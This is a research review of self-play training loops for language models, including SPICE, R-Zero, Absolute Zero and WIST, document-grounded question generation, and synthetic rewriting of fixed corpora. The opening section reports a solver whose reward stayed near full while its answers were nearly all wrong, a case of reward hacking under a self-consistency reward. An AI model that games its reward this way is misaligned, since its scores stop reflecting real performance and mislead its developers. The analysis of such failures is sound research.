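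The self-consistency runs collapsed to a shared wrong answer. The self-consistency reward makes the most common answer more probable, whether or not it is right. Once all 16 attempts agree on a wrong answer, each earns 1 and every advantage is zero, so nothing pushes the solver away from the error. Within about 200 steps, the gap between the solver's reward and its real accuracy was close to 1, the largest possible, which means it was earning nearly full reward for answers that were nearly all wrong.

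The other two Python runs failed even though they were graded against the true output, because the training pool filled with programs that had no single true output. The output of some depended on how Python ordered a set or displayed a decimal. Every program in the tiny language has a single true output, and there the runs with a grounded solver stayed near their starting level. They still learned less than the gated runs, so the gate may do more than remove ambiguity, though the test had only 150 questions.

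When the solver relied on self-consistency, giving the proposer access to true outputs made the Python run collapse faster. *Survive or Collapse* attributes this to cleaner programs, on which the solver's attempts converge sooner. In the tiny language, however, the run whose proposer had this access finished higher, at 38% against 18%.

R-Zero has no comparable gate. Its filter removes questions on which the ten answers agree too much or too little, but it can't distinguish a hard question from a badly posed one.

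### A gate that leaks

*Survive or Collapse* next let some bad programs through while rewarding the solver for self-consistency. The leak rate is the chance that a program that fails the check gets through anyway, so a 5% leak rate doesn't mean that 5% of the training tasks are bad. At a 5% leak rate, the gap between reward and real accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on the held-out test fell only from 67.4% to 66.8%. Test accuracy was still 65.1% at a leak rate of 20%, but it was 0.4% at 40%.

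The collapse did not show in a broader average that included other coding tests. At a leak rate of 40%, that average was 32.9%, slightly above its level before training.

The researchers also tried a strict gate for 150 steps followed by a 5% leak, in case early training was the vulnerable period. By step 450, accuracy was 42.0%, compared with 67.4% when the gate stayed strict throughout. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier run, in which the same leak from the beginning barely lowered test accuracy. Chance differences between runs may explain some of the discrepancy. No leak rate did better than a strict gate.

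### When the supply of usable tasks runs out

The stable runs also stopped improving. With the gate on and both rewards grounded, the solver learned quickly until about step 160, while the proposer was contributing new problems. It then improved more slowly until step 440, mostly by training again on stored tasks, and stagnated after that.

By the late stage of the strict-gate run in the leak experiment, only about 0.7% of proposals were entering the training pool. The loop generates 128 proposals per step, so the pool was gaining roughly one new task per step, while the solver trains on eight. The rest have to be stored tasks, and the solver can learn only so much from those before it has mastered them.

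Letting more invalid programs through the gate didn't raise the share of proposals admitted until the solver had already collapsed, so the gate wasn't what kept the other 99% out. *Survive or Collapse* concludes that most proposals failed because their difficulty didn't suit the solver, but it also describes the ceiling as a limit on the proposer's capacity to invent new problems. These explanations have different remedies. A proposer that keeps writing the same few programs needs fresh material, while one whose varied programs are all too easy needs to learn to write harder ones. Counting the rejected proposals by reason would show which problem the proposer had.

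The step numbers may not generalize. The experiment used one fairly small model and one type of task, and Absolute Zero did noticeably worse when limited to that type. A loop whose tasks also required inputs and programs as answers might have run longer on the same proposer's ideas.

*Survive or Collapse* suggests raising the ceiling through better curriculum design or by periodically adding external tasks, but doesn't test either. Retrieval could supply those tasks. The nearest evidence comes from Huang and colleagues, who mixed human-written mathematics problems into R-Zero's training data. Training on the mixture gave an average score of 45.7 over their ten benchmarks, against 45.0 for the human problems alone and 44.3 for R-Zero alone. The human problems came with correct answers, so the small gain could come from better grading as easily as from new material.

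### Which failure retrieval could fix

Corrupted data and an exhausted supply of tasks have different symptoms. With corrupted data, plenty of tasks still enter training, and rewards can climb while real accuracy falls. If the supply runs out, few new tasks enter, but the answers remain sound and accuracy holds steady. R-Zero clearly has corrupted data and may also have exhausted its supply of new tasks.

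Retrieval gives the proposer new documents to write about, which a gate can't do. It may also improve the reference answers, since an answer copied from a text doesn't depend on the solver's vote. But a document doesn't guarantee a well-posed question. "When did the Tay railway bridge open?" has two correct answers, 1878 and 1887, because there have been two bridges. If the proposer worked from a passage about the first, a solver that answered 1887 would get no reward. Like a program whose output changes between runs, the question has no single correct answer, but a second run won't reveal the problem.

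A loop with a weak gate could therefore take in new documents every day and still collapse. For the same reason, a loop that improves when retrieval is added doesn't by itself show that material was scarce, since the loop may have lacked reliable answers instead.

### Longer runs without documents

Better guidance for the proposer may provide some of the benefit expected from retrieval. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) ran a theorem-proving loop for 200 rounds, starting from 3,323 target theorems in Lean. For each target that the solver hasn't yet proved, the proposer writes a simpler, related theorem, and the solver attempts both. A third role, the Guide, scores how relevant the new theorem is to its target and how cleanly it is stated. The proposer's reward is this score multiplied by a reward for difficulty.

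All three roles started from the same 7-billion-parameter model. After 6.3 million generated proofs and theorems, the loop had solved more of the targets than a 671-billion-parameter model did with four attempts at each. Bailey and colleagues estimate from the shape of the curve that the loop would eventually solve 67.1% of them, a limit 7% higher than that of ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets alone. These figures count theorems from the training set, so they don't measure how well the trained model proves other theorems.

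Bailey and colleagues then removed parts of the design:

- Without the target theorems or the Guide, the loop did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. The proposer still wrote plenty of theorems of suitable difficulty, but they didn't help the solver prove the targets.
- Without the Guide alone, the estimated limit was 65.5%. More than 80% of the new theorems came to have conclusions of the form "A or B", against under 10% of the targets. The gap of 1.6 points is only a little larger than the uncertainty in the estimate, about 1.1.
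- With an untrained proposer, the solver soon mastered what the proposer could write, and usable theorems dwindled. The result was better than ordinary reinforcement learning but worse than the version without the Guide.

The targets are a fixed outside collection, so these results bear directly on whether fixed material makes a loop go stale. The loop did go stale with a frozen proposer, but training the proposer kept it improving for longer on the same 3,323 theorems. The loop does change which theorems it uses, but without a trained retriever. It follows a simple rule and stops writing new tasks for a target once the solver has proved it. *GASP* (2026) applies a related idea to coding, guiding the proposer with real questions that are hard for the model.

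The Guide also needed outside help. Bailey and colleagues wrote its instructions after reading the output of a long trial run and correcting the flaws they found. They kept it frozen during training, but expect that it would have to learn in order to help with the hardest problems. They suggest rewarding it for recognising theorems that quickly lead to a proof of the target. Liu and colleagues want something similar for the retriever.

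The solver can also cause the supply of useful tasks to run out. When Bailey and colleagues trained the solver with CISPO, a group-based method related to GRPO, its attempts became nearly identical. Pass rates clustered at 0% and 100%, the proposer received almost no reward, and the loop did no better than CISPO without self-play. *Survive or Collapse* used GRPO, so a loss of variety in the solver might explain part of the ceiling in its results, and new documents wouldn't necessarily fix that.

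*Explorer-Zero* replaces documents with an environment, such as AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and office applications. The proposer explores it, chooses a task and carries it out, so every task it sets is achievable. The loop saves the final state as the test of success and some earlier states as checkpoints. A solver that fails the whole task still earns credit for the checkpoints it reaches, which keeps hard tasks useful. With right-or-wrong rewards, eight failed attempts would all earn the same reward, and the solver would learn nothing from them. If failed attempts reach zero, one or two checkpoints with equal probability, the chance that all eight earn the same reward falls to about 1 in 2,000.

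On AppWorld, this training raised the share of tasks a 30-billion-parameter model completed from 25.2% to 59.7%. Reinforcement learning on human-written tasks reached 62.7%. A version whose proposer wrote tasks without exploring reached only 29.5%, but it also judged success by the most common final state among the solver's attempts, so the difference reflects both better tasks and better checking.

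The environment still supplies outside information, and training changes how the proposer explores it, so it is closer to the active search that Liu and colleagues call for than to a fixed corpus. When the researchers followed 200 steps of self-play with 150 steps on human-written tasks, the model reached 69.2%, so it still had something to learn from tasks it hadn't written. Steps in different loops aren't strictly comparable, but 200 is well short of the 440 at which the gated coding loop stagnated. It remains unclear whether exploring an environment prevents stagnation or only delays it.

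## SPICE: tasks written from a fixed collection of documents

SPICE, which Liu and colleagues at Meta released in October 2025, adds documents to the training loop in about the simplest way possible. It picks a document at random and shows it to the proposer but not the solver. The collection and the method of picking from it never change, so only the model can adapt. If a fixed collection makes the training material static, a model trained with SPICE should stop improving.

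### Why the solver doesn't see the document

Because the proposer and solver share the same parameters, a proposer without a document has no information that the solver lacks. It can still generate hard questions, such as the product of two long numbers, but it can't reliably answer them, so Absolute Zero gets its reference answers from a Python interpreter and R-Zero from a majority vote. With a document, the proposer can take the answer from the text, while the solver has to recall it or work it out without the document. A question can therefore be hard for the solver and still have a fairly trustworthy reference answer.

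Questions can also go wrong in new ways when the solver can't see the document. *INFUSER* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a similar loop, in which an untrained 8-billion-parameter model read lecture notes on cell membranes. The model asked which change would not increase the flow of ions "given" equation 14.2, which the solver couldn't see. Two of the four options were defensible, and the model's reference answer was neither of them. SPICE's instructions are meant to prevent this by banning phrases like "according to the text" and requiring each question to contain all the context it needs.

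Those instructions push the proposer towards reasoning and away from obscure facts, which is sensible because the loop is bad at teaching facts. If none of the solver's eight attempts at a question gives the correct date, those attempts don't teach it the date. Training mostly makes the solver more likely to give answers it could already give some of the time, though it might still learn some facts through the proposer's updates, which change the same parameters.

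### One iteration

Each iteration starts with 128 documents, cut to at most 5,992 tokens. For each one, the proposer first decides which of two formats suits the text:

- A multiple-choice question has four options, and the verifier only compares letters.
- A free-form question has a short answer, such as a whole number, a mathematical expression or a phrase of up to three words. A program called Math-Verify checks whether two expressions are equivalent, and other answers must match exactly.

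These formats allow SPICE to work outside mathematics and code, because most documents contain a number or a name that can serve as an answer.

The proposer then writes questions until at least one is valid, with a limit of 1,024 attempts per document. A question counts as valid if the software can parse it and its answer, but nothing checks that the answer follows from the document. SPICE keeps eight of the attempts, preserving the proportion of valid to invalid ones, and the solver answers each valid question eight times. The solver's results determine the proposer's reward for a valid question, and an invalid question earns −0.1.

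To train the solver, SPICE picks one valid question per document at random, regardless of its pass rate. A question that the solver always gets right is as likely to be picked as one it gets right half the time, although the solver can learn only from the second. Difficulty affects the loop only through what the proposer learns to write. *D²Evo* (2026), a competing method, describes SPICE's lack of control over the difficulty of both documents and training tasks as a weakness.

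### Rewarding questions that the solver gets half right

If the solver answers a share $p$ of its eight attempts correctly, the variance of the results is $p(1-p)$, which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when $p$ is one half. The proposer's reward depends on the distance from that maximum:

$$r = \exp\left(-\frac{(p(1-p) - 0.25)^2}{0.02}\right)$$

| Correct out of eight | Variance | SPICE's reward | Absolute Zero's reward |
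|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.109 | 0.37 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 0.188 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.234 | 0.99 | 0.625 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |

SPICE's reward is symmetrical, so six correct answers get the same reward as two. It is also fairly flat near the top, with anything from two to six correct answers getting at least 0.82, so it only slightly favors tasks that are answered correctly exactly half the time.

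The reward favors multiple-choice questions over free-form ones when the solver can't answer either. If the solver guesses at random among four options, it will be right twice in eight attempts on average, and the proposer's reward, averaged over all possible outcomes, is about 0.68. A free-form question that the solver can't answer gets no correct answers and earns 0.04. The proposer can therefore earn a fairly high reward by writing multiple-choice questions about obscure facts that the solver has no way to work out, and the solver's update will then reinforce whatever it happened to write before a correct guess.

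Chen and colleagues make a broader objection to aiming for a solver success rate of half. A question can look hard because it is ambiguous, doesn't fit its source, or has a wrong reference answer. Like *CompassPlay*, they give the proposer more reward for questions that help with a reference set, in their case 800 science questions with known answers. With a fixed pool of 12,260 textbook passages, their 8-billion-parameter solver gained 7.2 points on mathematics when the proposer was trained and 2.6 when it was frozen. The 800 questions are outside information that SPICE doesn't have, so the two methods' results aren't directly comparable, but the experiment shows that this fixed collection was more useful when the proposer learned.

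### A harder question from the same passage

Liu and colleagues show questions the proposer generated from one passage at two stages of training. The passage gives the diameters of the Sun and Moon and the Earth's distance from the Sun, and explains that the Moon must appear the same size as the Sun in a solar eclipse. At step 50, the proposer generated a question about the Moon's diameter, which the passage states.

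At step 480, it asked about an alien planet with a moon 3,475 km across, orbiting at 374,000 km, that exactly covers a star the size of the Sun. How far away is the star? Equal apparent size means that diameter divided by distance is the same for both bodies, so

$$d = 374{,}000 \times \frac{1{,}391{,}000}{3{,}475} \approx 149.7 \text{ million km}$$

The nearest option is 149.6 million km, the Earth–Sun distance from the passage. An early version of the solver guessed that stars are perhaps a thousand times farther away than moons and chose 374 million. A later version set up the ratio and answered correctly.

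These two questions are of different kinds but come from the same document, which is how a loop could keep getting new material out of old text. The Sun and Moon are only thinly disguised, though, so a solver that recognises them can pick the familiar distance without doing the calculation. This is also a single example that the researchers chose.

SPICE also measured how the proposer and solver changed during training by freezing one at step 200 and pairing it with later versions of the other, up to step 640, on 128 documents. The frozen solver's pass rate fell from 55% to 35% on questions from later proposers, while the pass rate on the frozen proposer's questions rose from 55% to 85% with later solvers. At an average pass rate of 85%, at least 27% of groups of eight attempts would be all right or all wrong, and the solver would learn nothing from them. At 55%, the minimum is only 1%. A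 loop with a frozen proposer would therefore waste more of its attempts as the solver improved.

The rise to 85% is good evidence that the solver improved at this sort of question. The fall to 35% is harder to interpret, because more ambiguous questions or more wrong reference answers would also lower the pass rate. To distinguish harder questions from flawed ones, Chen and colleagues gave their proposer's questions to both the untrained 8-billion-parameter model and GPT-5.4, a much stronger model. Over 90 iterations, the stronger model's lead grew from 5.0 to 13.6 points, which suggests that the questions came to require more ability. The same test would show whether SPICE's questions also became harder.

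### Results against other loops

Liu and colleagues trained four base models for 640 iterations on 20,000 documents, half of them mathematical and half on general subjects. They compared SPICE with R-Zero, with Absolute Zero, and with a version in which a frozen 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote the questions from the same documents. The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks, seven in mathematics and four in general reasoning:

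| Model | Before training | Frozen 32B proposer | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35.8 | 43.0 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.0 | 45.6 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 21.0 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 28.2 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 32.4 |

SPICE came first every time, by 1.9 to 3.5 points over the next best method.

In the version with a frozen proposer, only the solver adapts. The corpus, the sampling and the question writer stay the same for the whole run, so the solver trains on an essentially fixed distribution of tasks. This version still produced between 46% and 79% of SPICE's gain, depending on the model. A proposer that learned added another 1.9 to 4.2 points, even though it was far smaller than the frozen one. Adaptation therefore helped, but a static source of tasks appears to have provided much of the gain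 over a run of this length.

On OctoThinker-8B, SPICE's score matches the best of the other methods to the decimal on seven of the 11 benchmarks, including some with thousands of questions. So many exact ties would be a remarkable coincidence, and the paper doesn't explain them.

In *WIST*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) independently rebuilt SPICE from its published description, since the code wasn't public, and trained it for 50 steps on mathematical documents. SPICE again beat R-Zero on all four of these models, but by 0.5 to 2.7 points, compared with 2.4 to 5.4 in the original. The shorter run and narrower corpus may explain some of the difference. Using documents does seem to help, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

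### What happens without the documents

In a separate comparison, Liu and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B improved from 35.8 to 43.9 when trained with documents and to 40.7 when trained without them. Training without documents therefore gained 4.9 points, or 60% of the 8.1 points gained with them.

The paper doesn't describe the run without documents, which averaged 40.7. It lists the same average for the Absolute Zero baseline and for SPICE with Absolute Zero's reward. Those two entries agree on all 11 benchmarks, so they are almost certainly the same run. The run without documents could be that one again or a different one that happened to get the same average.

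If 40.7 is the Absolute Zero run, then the version "without documents" trained on coding tasks with a Python interpreter to check the answers, so it had another reliable outside signal. R-Zero, at 39.5, is the baseline that clearly had no outside signal. Compared with R-Zero, documents would account for 5.4 of SPICE's 9.1 points, which is more than half.

(The 43.9 is also a little below SPICE's main result of 44.9. In a web article on the project, updated in June 2026, Liu and colleagues explain that the full system adds mixed question formats and the variance reward.)

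*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a successor with the same first author, provides a cleaner test. The proposer writes small games as programs, using a randomly drawn passage for inspiration, and the solver plays them. The full system raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score from 50.2 to 58.3. Removing only the documents reduced the best score to 53.5, so here they account for about 60% of the gain.

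The reason is that the system kept writing similar games when it had no documents. By a standard measure of diversity, the full system produced 68 effectively distinct games per 100, and the version without documents produced four. That version once wrote the same rotating-maze game 41 times in a row. Its scores peaked at around step 111 of 400 and then declined.

However, varied documents weren't enough. Another SPADE run kept the documents but neither trained the proposer nor let it consult a memory of past games. Its games were just as diverse, at 70 per 100, yet the solver's best score was 40.5, well below where it started. This fits the distinction between running out of new content and running out of tasks at the right difficulty. Random documents prevented the first problem, but the loop needed something else to deal with the second.

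### Corpus, question format and reward

SPICE's other ablations, in which the researchers changed one part of the design, also use Qwen3-4B. Two of them test whether a mixed corpus and mixed question formats help. The "overall" scores printed for some versions don't match the average of their 11 individual scores, so the last column recalculates it:

| Version | Mathematics | General reasoning | Overall as printed | Overall recalculated |
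|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical documents only | 53.4 | 29.8 | 43.2 | 45.0 |
| General documents only | 44.4 | 37.0 | 41.7 | 41.7 |
| Multiple choice only | 46.9 | 35.7 | 42.0 | 43.0 |
| Free-form only | 52.5 | 31.8 | 43.7 | 45.1 |
| Full mixture | 50.6 | 35.0 | 44.9 | 44.9 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that combining both corpora and both formats works best overall. By the recalculated averages, mathematical documents alone or free-form questions alone do just as well as the combination. The combination is more balanced, and it ranks first if mathematics and general reasoning are weighted equally. Each kind of material mainly helps with its own kind of test. The same may be true of format, since three of the four general benchmarks are multiple choice and the solver may benefit from practice with multiple-choice questions.

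In SPICE, adding general documents to mathematical ones raised general reasoning scores by about five points but lowered mathematics scores by about three. This is a mild reason to doubt that more diverse documents would improve every skill.

The reward comparison is weaker evidence than the scores suggest. SPICE's reward scores 44.9, R-Zero's 43.6, and a simple rule that gives 1 for any question with mixed results 41.4. The lowest score, 40.7 for Absolute Zero's reward, seems to come from the full Absolute Zero system, which also differs in its tasks, verifier and training method, so it doesn't establish that rewarding failure is a bad idea. The 1.3-point gap between the top two is also small. When Chen and colleagues trained their own 8-billion-parameter model three times, the standard deviation was 1.0 point on general reasoning and 2.8 on mathematics and physics.

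### Is the corpus close to inexhaustible?

Liu and colleagues describe the documents as a "near-inexhaustible" source. Their run made 81,920 draws (640 steps of 128) from 20,000 documents, or about 4.1 per document. An appendix gives two to three uses per document, which doesn't fit the other figures. If the draws were independent, about 28% of the documents would still have been unused at step 200. At step 480, about 95% of draws would have been of documents already used.

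The solver kept improving on the frozen proposer's questions through that later period, so reusing documents didn't stop it from learning. This counts against the strong claim that a fixed corpus soon becomes useless. But four uses per document is few for a text of several thousand words, and the run stopped at its planned length, so it gives no estimate of when the supply would run out.

In the web article, Liu and colleagues go further, inferring from "no saturation" at 20,000 documents that the ceiling is the corpus and not the loop. This doesn't follow, because a run that is still improving doesn't show what would eventually stop it. Training on 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 documents until each run stopped improving would test the claim. The corpus would be the limit if runs on the smaller collections stopped improving first, whereas if all three stopped at the same point, the limit would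 be elsewhere in the loop.

The related experiments don't settle this either. *INFUSER* made 12,800 draws from its 12,260 passages, or about one per passage. At 128 documents a step, the rebuilt SPICE would have made only 6,400 draws from a collection of 20,000.

SPICE also leaves the connections between documents unused, because its proposer sees one document at a time and can't ask a question that depends on two. Twenty thousand documents make about 200 million pairs, most of them useless but some presumably not. *SPARK* (2026) uses such connections by first linking the contents of many scientific papers into a fixed graph, from which the proposer writes its questions. It outperformed self-play on plain documents, and its lead grew with the number of links a question required. How much material a fixed collection provides therefore depends partly on how the training loop uses it.

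### Documents picked without regard to the solver

SPICE draws the eclipse passage as often as any other, even after the solver has mastered everything the proposer can ask about it. The position paper correctly criticizes this sampling as static, even though the questions change. Liu and colleagues concede in the web article that the model's interaction with the corpus is "thin" and suggest connecting the proposer to a search service instead.

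*WIST* does roughly that, and it also tests whether the choice of documents should depend on the solver. The model builds a tree of topics, where a branch might run from mathematics to calculus to differential equations to one solution method. It searches the web for the topic at the end of a branch, and the proposer writes questions from the pages it finds. A question counts as a success for its topic if the solver gets three to five of eight attempts right. The system keeps each topic's five most recent results and favours topics with more successes, but it sometimes tries uncertain ones.

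Li and colleagues compared this with a version that picks topics at random, and with their rebuilt SPICE. For medicine, SPICE used a fixed collection of medical papers:

| Test | SPICE, fixed corpus | Web, random topics | Web, topics chosen by feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics and general reasoning | 41.8 | 41.9 | 43.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, medicine | 36.5 | 36.4 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, medicine | 53.1 | 54.3 | 55.0 |
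| Qwen3-14B, medicine | 56.3 | 55.4 | 59.1 |

On average across these tests, random topics from the open web had only a small lead over a fixed corpus, and most of that lead came from the 8-billion-parameter model. Choosing topics by feedback beat choosing them at random in all four cases, by 0.3 to 3.7 points. This suggests that choosing topics by feedback matters more than having fresh material, at least in runs too short to exhaust a corpus. The evidence is fairly thin, because about two thirds of the gap in the first row comes from a single mathematics competition benchmark and one of the medical gaps is negligible.

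The part of *WIST* that learns from the solver is also very small, just a tally of recent results for each topic. The search engine and the model that filters pages by title stay fixed. A training loop can apparently get some benefit from adapting its choice of documents without training a retriever.

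## How much training material one fixed body of text can give

SPICE's run ended after about four uses of each document, too early to show when the supply would run out. Other experiments reuse the same text many more times. A language model rewrites a set of documents repeatedly in different forms, and a model then trains on the result by ordinary next-word prediction. These experiments have no solver and usually only one round, so they aren't self-generated task loops, but they test whether a fixed text gets used up.

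How much training material a text can give may depend on whether the model is meant to learn the text's facts, which are limited in number, or to use the text to practise skills that apply to other texts. Most of the experiments measured the learning of facts.

### Active Reading

In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025), Lin, Berges and colleagues at Meta gave a model one document and prompted it to propose strategies, specific to that document, for remembering everything in it. For an article on the Tay bridges, the model might propose a timeline, a quiz and a comparison of the two designs. The researchers then prompted the model to apply one of these strategies to the document, and each output became training text. In another version, they also told the model what kind of test to prepare for, such as a trivia competition. The model first wrote questions that covered the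 document and then derived strategies from them.

The main test has 3,449 questions about obscure facts in Wikipedia. From the articles containing the answers, about 0.1% of Wikipedia, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 4 billion words, or roughly half a million or more per article. A model of the same size trained on this text and answered without seeing the articles. Lin and colleagues also tried simpler uses of the same documents, and repeated the experiment with company financial reports. These are the percentages of correct answers:

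| Training text | Wikipedia facts | Facts in company reports |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.9 |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9 | 18.4 |
| Paraphrases | 25.7 | 43.9 |
| Questions and answers | 47.9 | 44.2 |
| Active Reading | 63.3 | 66.2 |
| Active Reading, test known | 66.3 | 61.5 |
| None, but with the document supplied | 65.9 | 84.7 |

As the amount of synthetic text grew, accuracy levelled off early with paraphrases and later with questions and answers. With Active Reading, it was still rising at 4 billion words. Every run had the same number of training steps, so runs with less text repeated it more often. The gain therefore came from more varied text, not longer training.

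The extra text mostly restated facts that were already there. Lin and colleagues checked whether the synthetic text contained the answers to a sample of 100 questions. With every method, 75 pieces of text per document were enough to cover most of the answers. Question-and-answer pairs covered the most but taught the model less than Active Reading did. Evidently, a fact can appear in the training text well before the model can recall it reliably, and restating it in new ways helps.

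The model that wrote the training text didn't have to be stronger than the model that learned from it. The smaller model scored 62.3% when a 70-billion-parameter model wrote the text, compared with 66.3% when a model its own size did. (The results for a 70-billion-parameter learner are hard to interpret because its listed score before training is 75.8%, while a Llama model almost six times larger gets 17.1% on the full benchmark. Perhaps the 70-billion-parameter model had the documents in its context when it was tested.) The writing model also never changed, so Active Reading shows how far a fixed writer can get with a fixed text in one round.

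### When more rewriting stops helping

An earlier method, EntiGraph, used a stronger model to write the training text. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo list the people, places and ideas in each of 265 articles and short books, then write about how pairs and triples of them relate. This turned 1.3 million tokens into 455 million. Training on the synthetic text raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on four-choice questions about the sources from 39.5% to 56.2%, with each doubling of the synthetic text adding roughly the same amount. GPT-4 scored 51.3% without the sources, so its own knowledge can't explain the whole gain. The researchers also built a simple mathematical model in which accuracy stops rising once EntiGraph has written out every link that follows from the source. For example, if a text links A to B and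 B to C, EntiGraph can add the link from A to C.

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Mixed Training*, used the same 265 texts and reached a plateau. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote its own training text using paraphrases, EntiGraph, Active Reading, or questions and answers with short explanations. All four methods showed signs of levelling off. Active Reading did so too, by 700 million tokens, when a 70-billion-parameter model wrote the text. The Meta result may differ because that run ended before the plateau, since 700 million tokens is 2.6 million per text, probably two or three times what the Meta researchers generated per article.

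When the synthetic training text was half questions and answers and half Active Reading, accuracy kept rising up to 700 million tokens and reached 67.0%. It reached 68.2% when each Active Reading text also had to focus on a particular question. The original model with a retriever and reranker scored 65.3%. Using a 70-billion-parameter model to write the synthetic text helped substantially, so a model that trains only on text it writes itself might not reach the same accuracy.

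The plateau also depends on how the training data presents the rewritten text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, started from 200 million tokens of web text and used an outside model to write the new text. Rephrasing levelled off at about 32 versions per document, where it helped as much as having 1.48 times as much original text. Joining all versions of a document into one long document raised that figure to 1.64, and inserting explanations of how each part of a document leads to the next raised it to 1.80. So a text may still yield useful training material after one way of rewriting it stops helping.

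### Retraining the writer when progress stops

*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) comes closer to testing Liu and colleagues' argument, because its writer adapts to the learner. The learner trains until its loss on a separate reference set stops improving. Reinforcement learning then updates the writer, rewarding text that is well written, faithful to its source and useful to the learner in its current state. To measure usefulness, Yu and Xiong train a copy of the learner on the reference set and see how far its loss on the new text falls. A large fall suggests that a model would learn related things from the text and the reference set. The updated writer rewrites every document, and the learner resumes training on the old and new text together.

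They trained a 400-million-parameter model on 0.8 billion tokens of web text, a tenth of what a model of that size would ideally have. "Equivalent fresh text" is the amount of new text that would have given the same accuracy in a single pass:

| Training text | Average on nine benchmarks (%) | Equivalent fresh text (billion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, repeated | 46.8 | 6.6 |
| Rewritten, no reward for usefulness | 49.1 | 17.8 |
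| Rewritten, all three rewards | 50.3 | 34.1 |
| Fresh text throughout | 51.2 | 48.0 |

Rewarding usefulness nearly doubled the value of the corpus. With a larger model, the useful share of old text dropped quickly, while each updated writer produced a higher share of useful text. But the process stopped improving after three iterations. The corpus ran out for this writer, though much later than repetition alone would suggest.

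This supports part of Liu and colleagues' case, since rewriting a text the same way every time became less useful and adapting the rewrites to the learner helped. But the system adapted only the rewrites. It used every document in every iteration and had no retriever to train.

Some knowledge may also have come from outside the corpus, because the writer started as a fully trained model and other models graded its work. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) mostly removed these outside sources in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*. Their writer was the same size as the learner and had trained only on the same 5 billion tokens, plus 1,000 sample rewrites from an outside model to teach it to follow the instructions. It turned documents into tutorials, tables, question-and-answer lists or mathematical explanations.

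At every model size up to 3 billion parameters, the best mixture of original and rewritten text beat the original alone. Training the largest model on the original for more than three passes made it worse at predicting new text. Results with the best mixture were still improving slightly at the largest budget, which was enough for 24 passes over the original. At that budget, 71% of the best mixture was rewritten text, up from 13% at the smallest. A model can therefore learn more from a text by rewriting it, even when it knows little beyond that text.

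### Text with almost no source behind it

Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, tested what happens when a model doesn't rewrite documents at all. In each of three rounds, an OLMo-2 model generated a billion tokens and then trained on them. It started each piece from nothing, or from the first 3 or 64 tokens of a real text. These are the average scores on six general benchmarks, which mix facts with reasoning:

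| Model size and real tokens at the start | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, none | 59.9 | 59.5 | 58.9 | 58.6 |
| 7 billion, 3 | 59.9 | 59.2 | 58.7 | 58.4 |
| 7 billion, 64 | 59.9 | 59.8 | 59.5 | 59.0 |
| 13 billion, none | 65.3 | 64.5 | 64.2 | 63.6 |
| 13 billion, 3 | 65.3 | 64.6 | 64.0 | 63.1 |
| 13 billion, 64 | 65.3 | 64.0 | 63.9 | 63.6 |

Every average score fell in every round, though a few individual scores rose briefly. With 64 real tokens, for example, the smaller model's score on a sentence-completion test rose from 81.3 to 81.8, then fell to 81.2 by the third round.

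In the first round only, the researchers also tried filtering the text by perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts it. The smaller model generated three billion tokens from nothing and trained on the third with the lowest, middle or highest perplexity. The average score was 59.8 with the lowest third, 59.9 with the middle and 59.5 with the highest, so the middle third avoided the loss but brought no gain.

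As a control, the models trained on a billion tokens of real text instead. The larger model scored 65.3 or 65.1, depending on the collection, so the real text did almost no harm but didn't help. The smaller model rose to 60.6 with one collection and 66.3 with the other. The 66.3 is strange because it puts the smaller model above the larger one after a little more training on text it had already trained on.

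Nakamura and colleagues conclude that the decline is inherent in this kind of training, and that successful self-improvement depends on what its human designers add. Their experiment had no tasks, no verifier and hardly any source text, so it is weak evidence about rewriting documents. Even its main result may not hold in every case. *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026) reports temporary gains in reasoning, mathematics and code when a much smaller model trained on about 5 million tokens it had written unprompted, but the effect varied between models.

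### Facts and skills

Active Reading taught facts without improving skills. Lin and colleagues applied it to all six million Wikipedia articles, generated a trillion tokens, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on them and an equal amount of general text. The model's accuracy on obscure facts rose from 7.3% to 23.5%, but its accuracy fell from 54.4% to 48.6% on school mathematics problems and from 48.0% to 39.4% on short programming tasks. The training method may have caused the decline, but there is no sign that studying an encyclopedia in many ways improves a model's reasoning.

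EntiGraph's main test also measured knowledge of particular texts. Han and colleagues used the same questions but found that the model had learned a skill as well as facts. Adding questions and answers about unrelated medical records to the training data helped it answer questions about the 265 texts, presumably because it had practised recalling facts and explaining its answers. Questions about the texts helped more, since they also taught the facts.

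There is less evidence on reasoning skills. Yu and Xiong's benchmarks mix knowledge with common-sense reasoning. Roberts and colleagues found that rewriting helped with mathematics and code at every budget, while on general question answering the original text alone was better for up to six passes. But they measured how well the model predicted the correct answers, not whether it could produce them. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (2025) describes training a model repeatedly on a fixed text and the model's own written reasoning about it. Over the rounds, results improved on one mathematics benchmark and worsened on an easier one, though they stayed better than those from training on the raw text.

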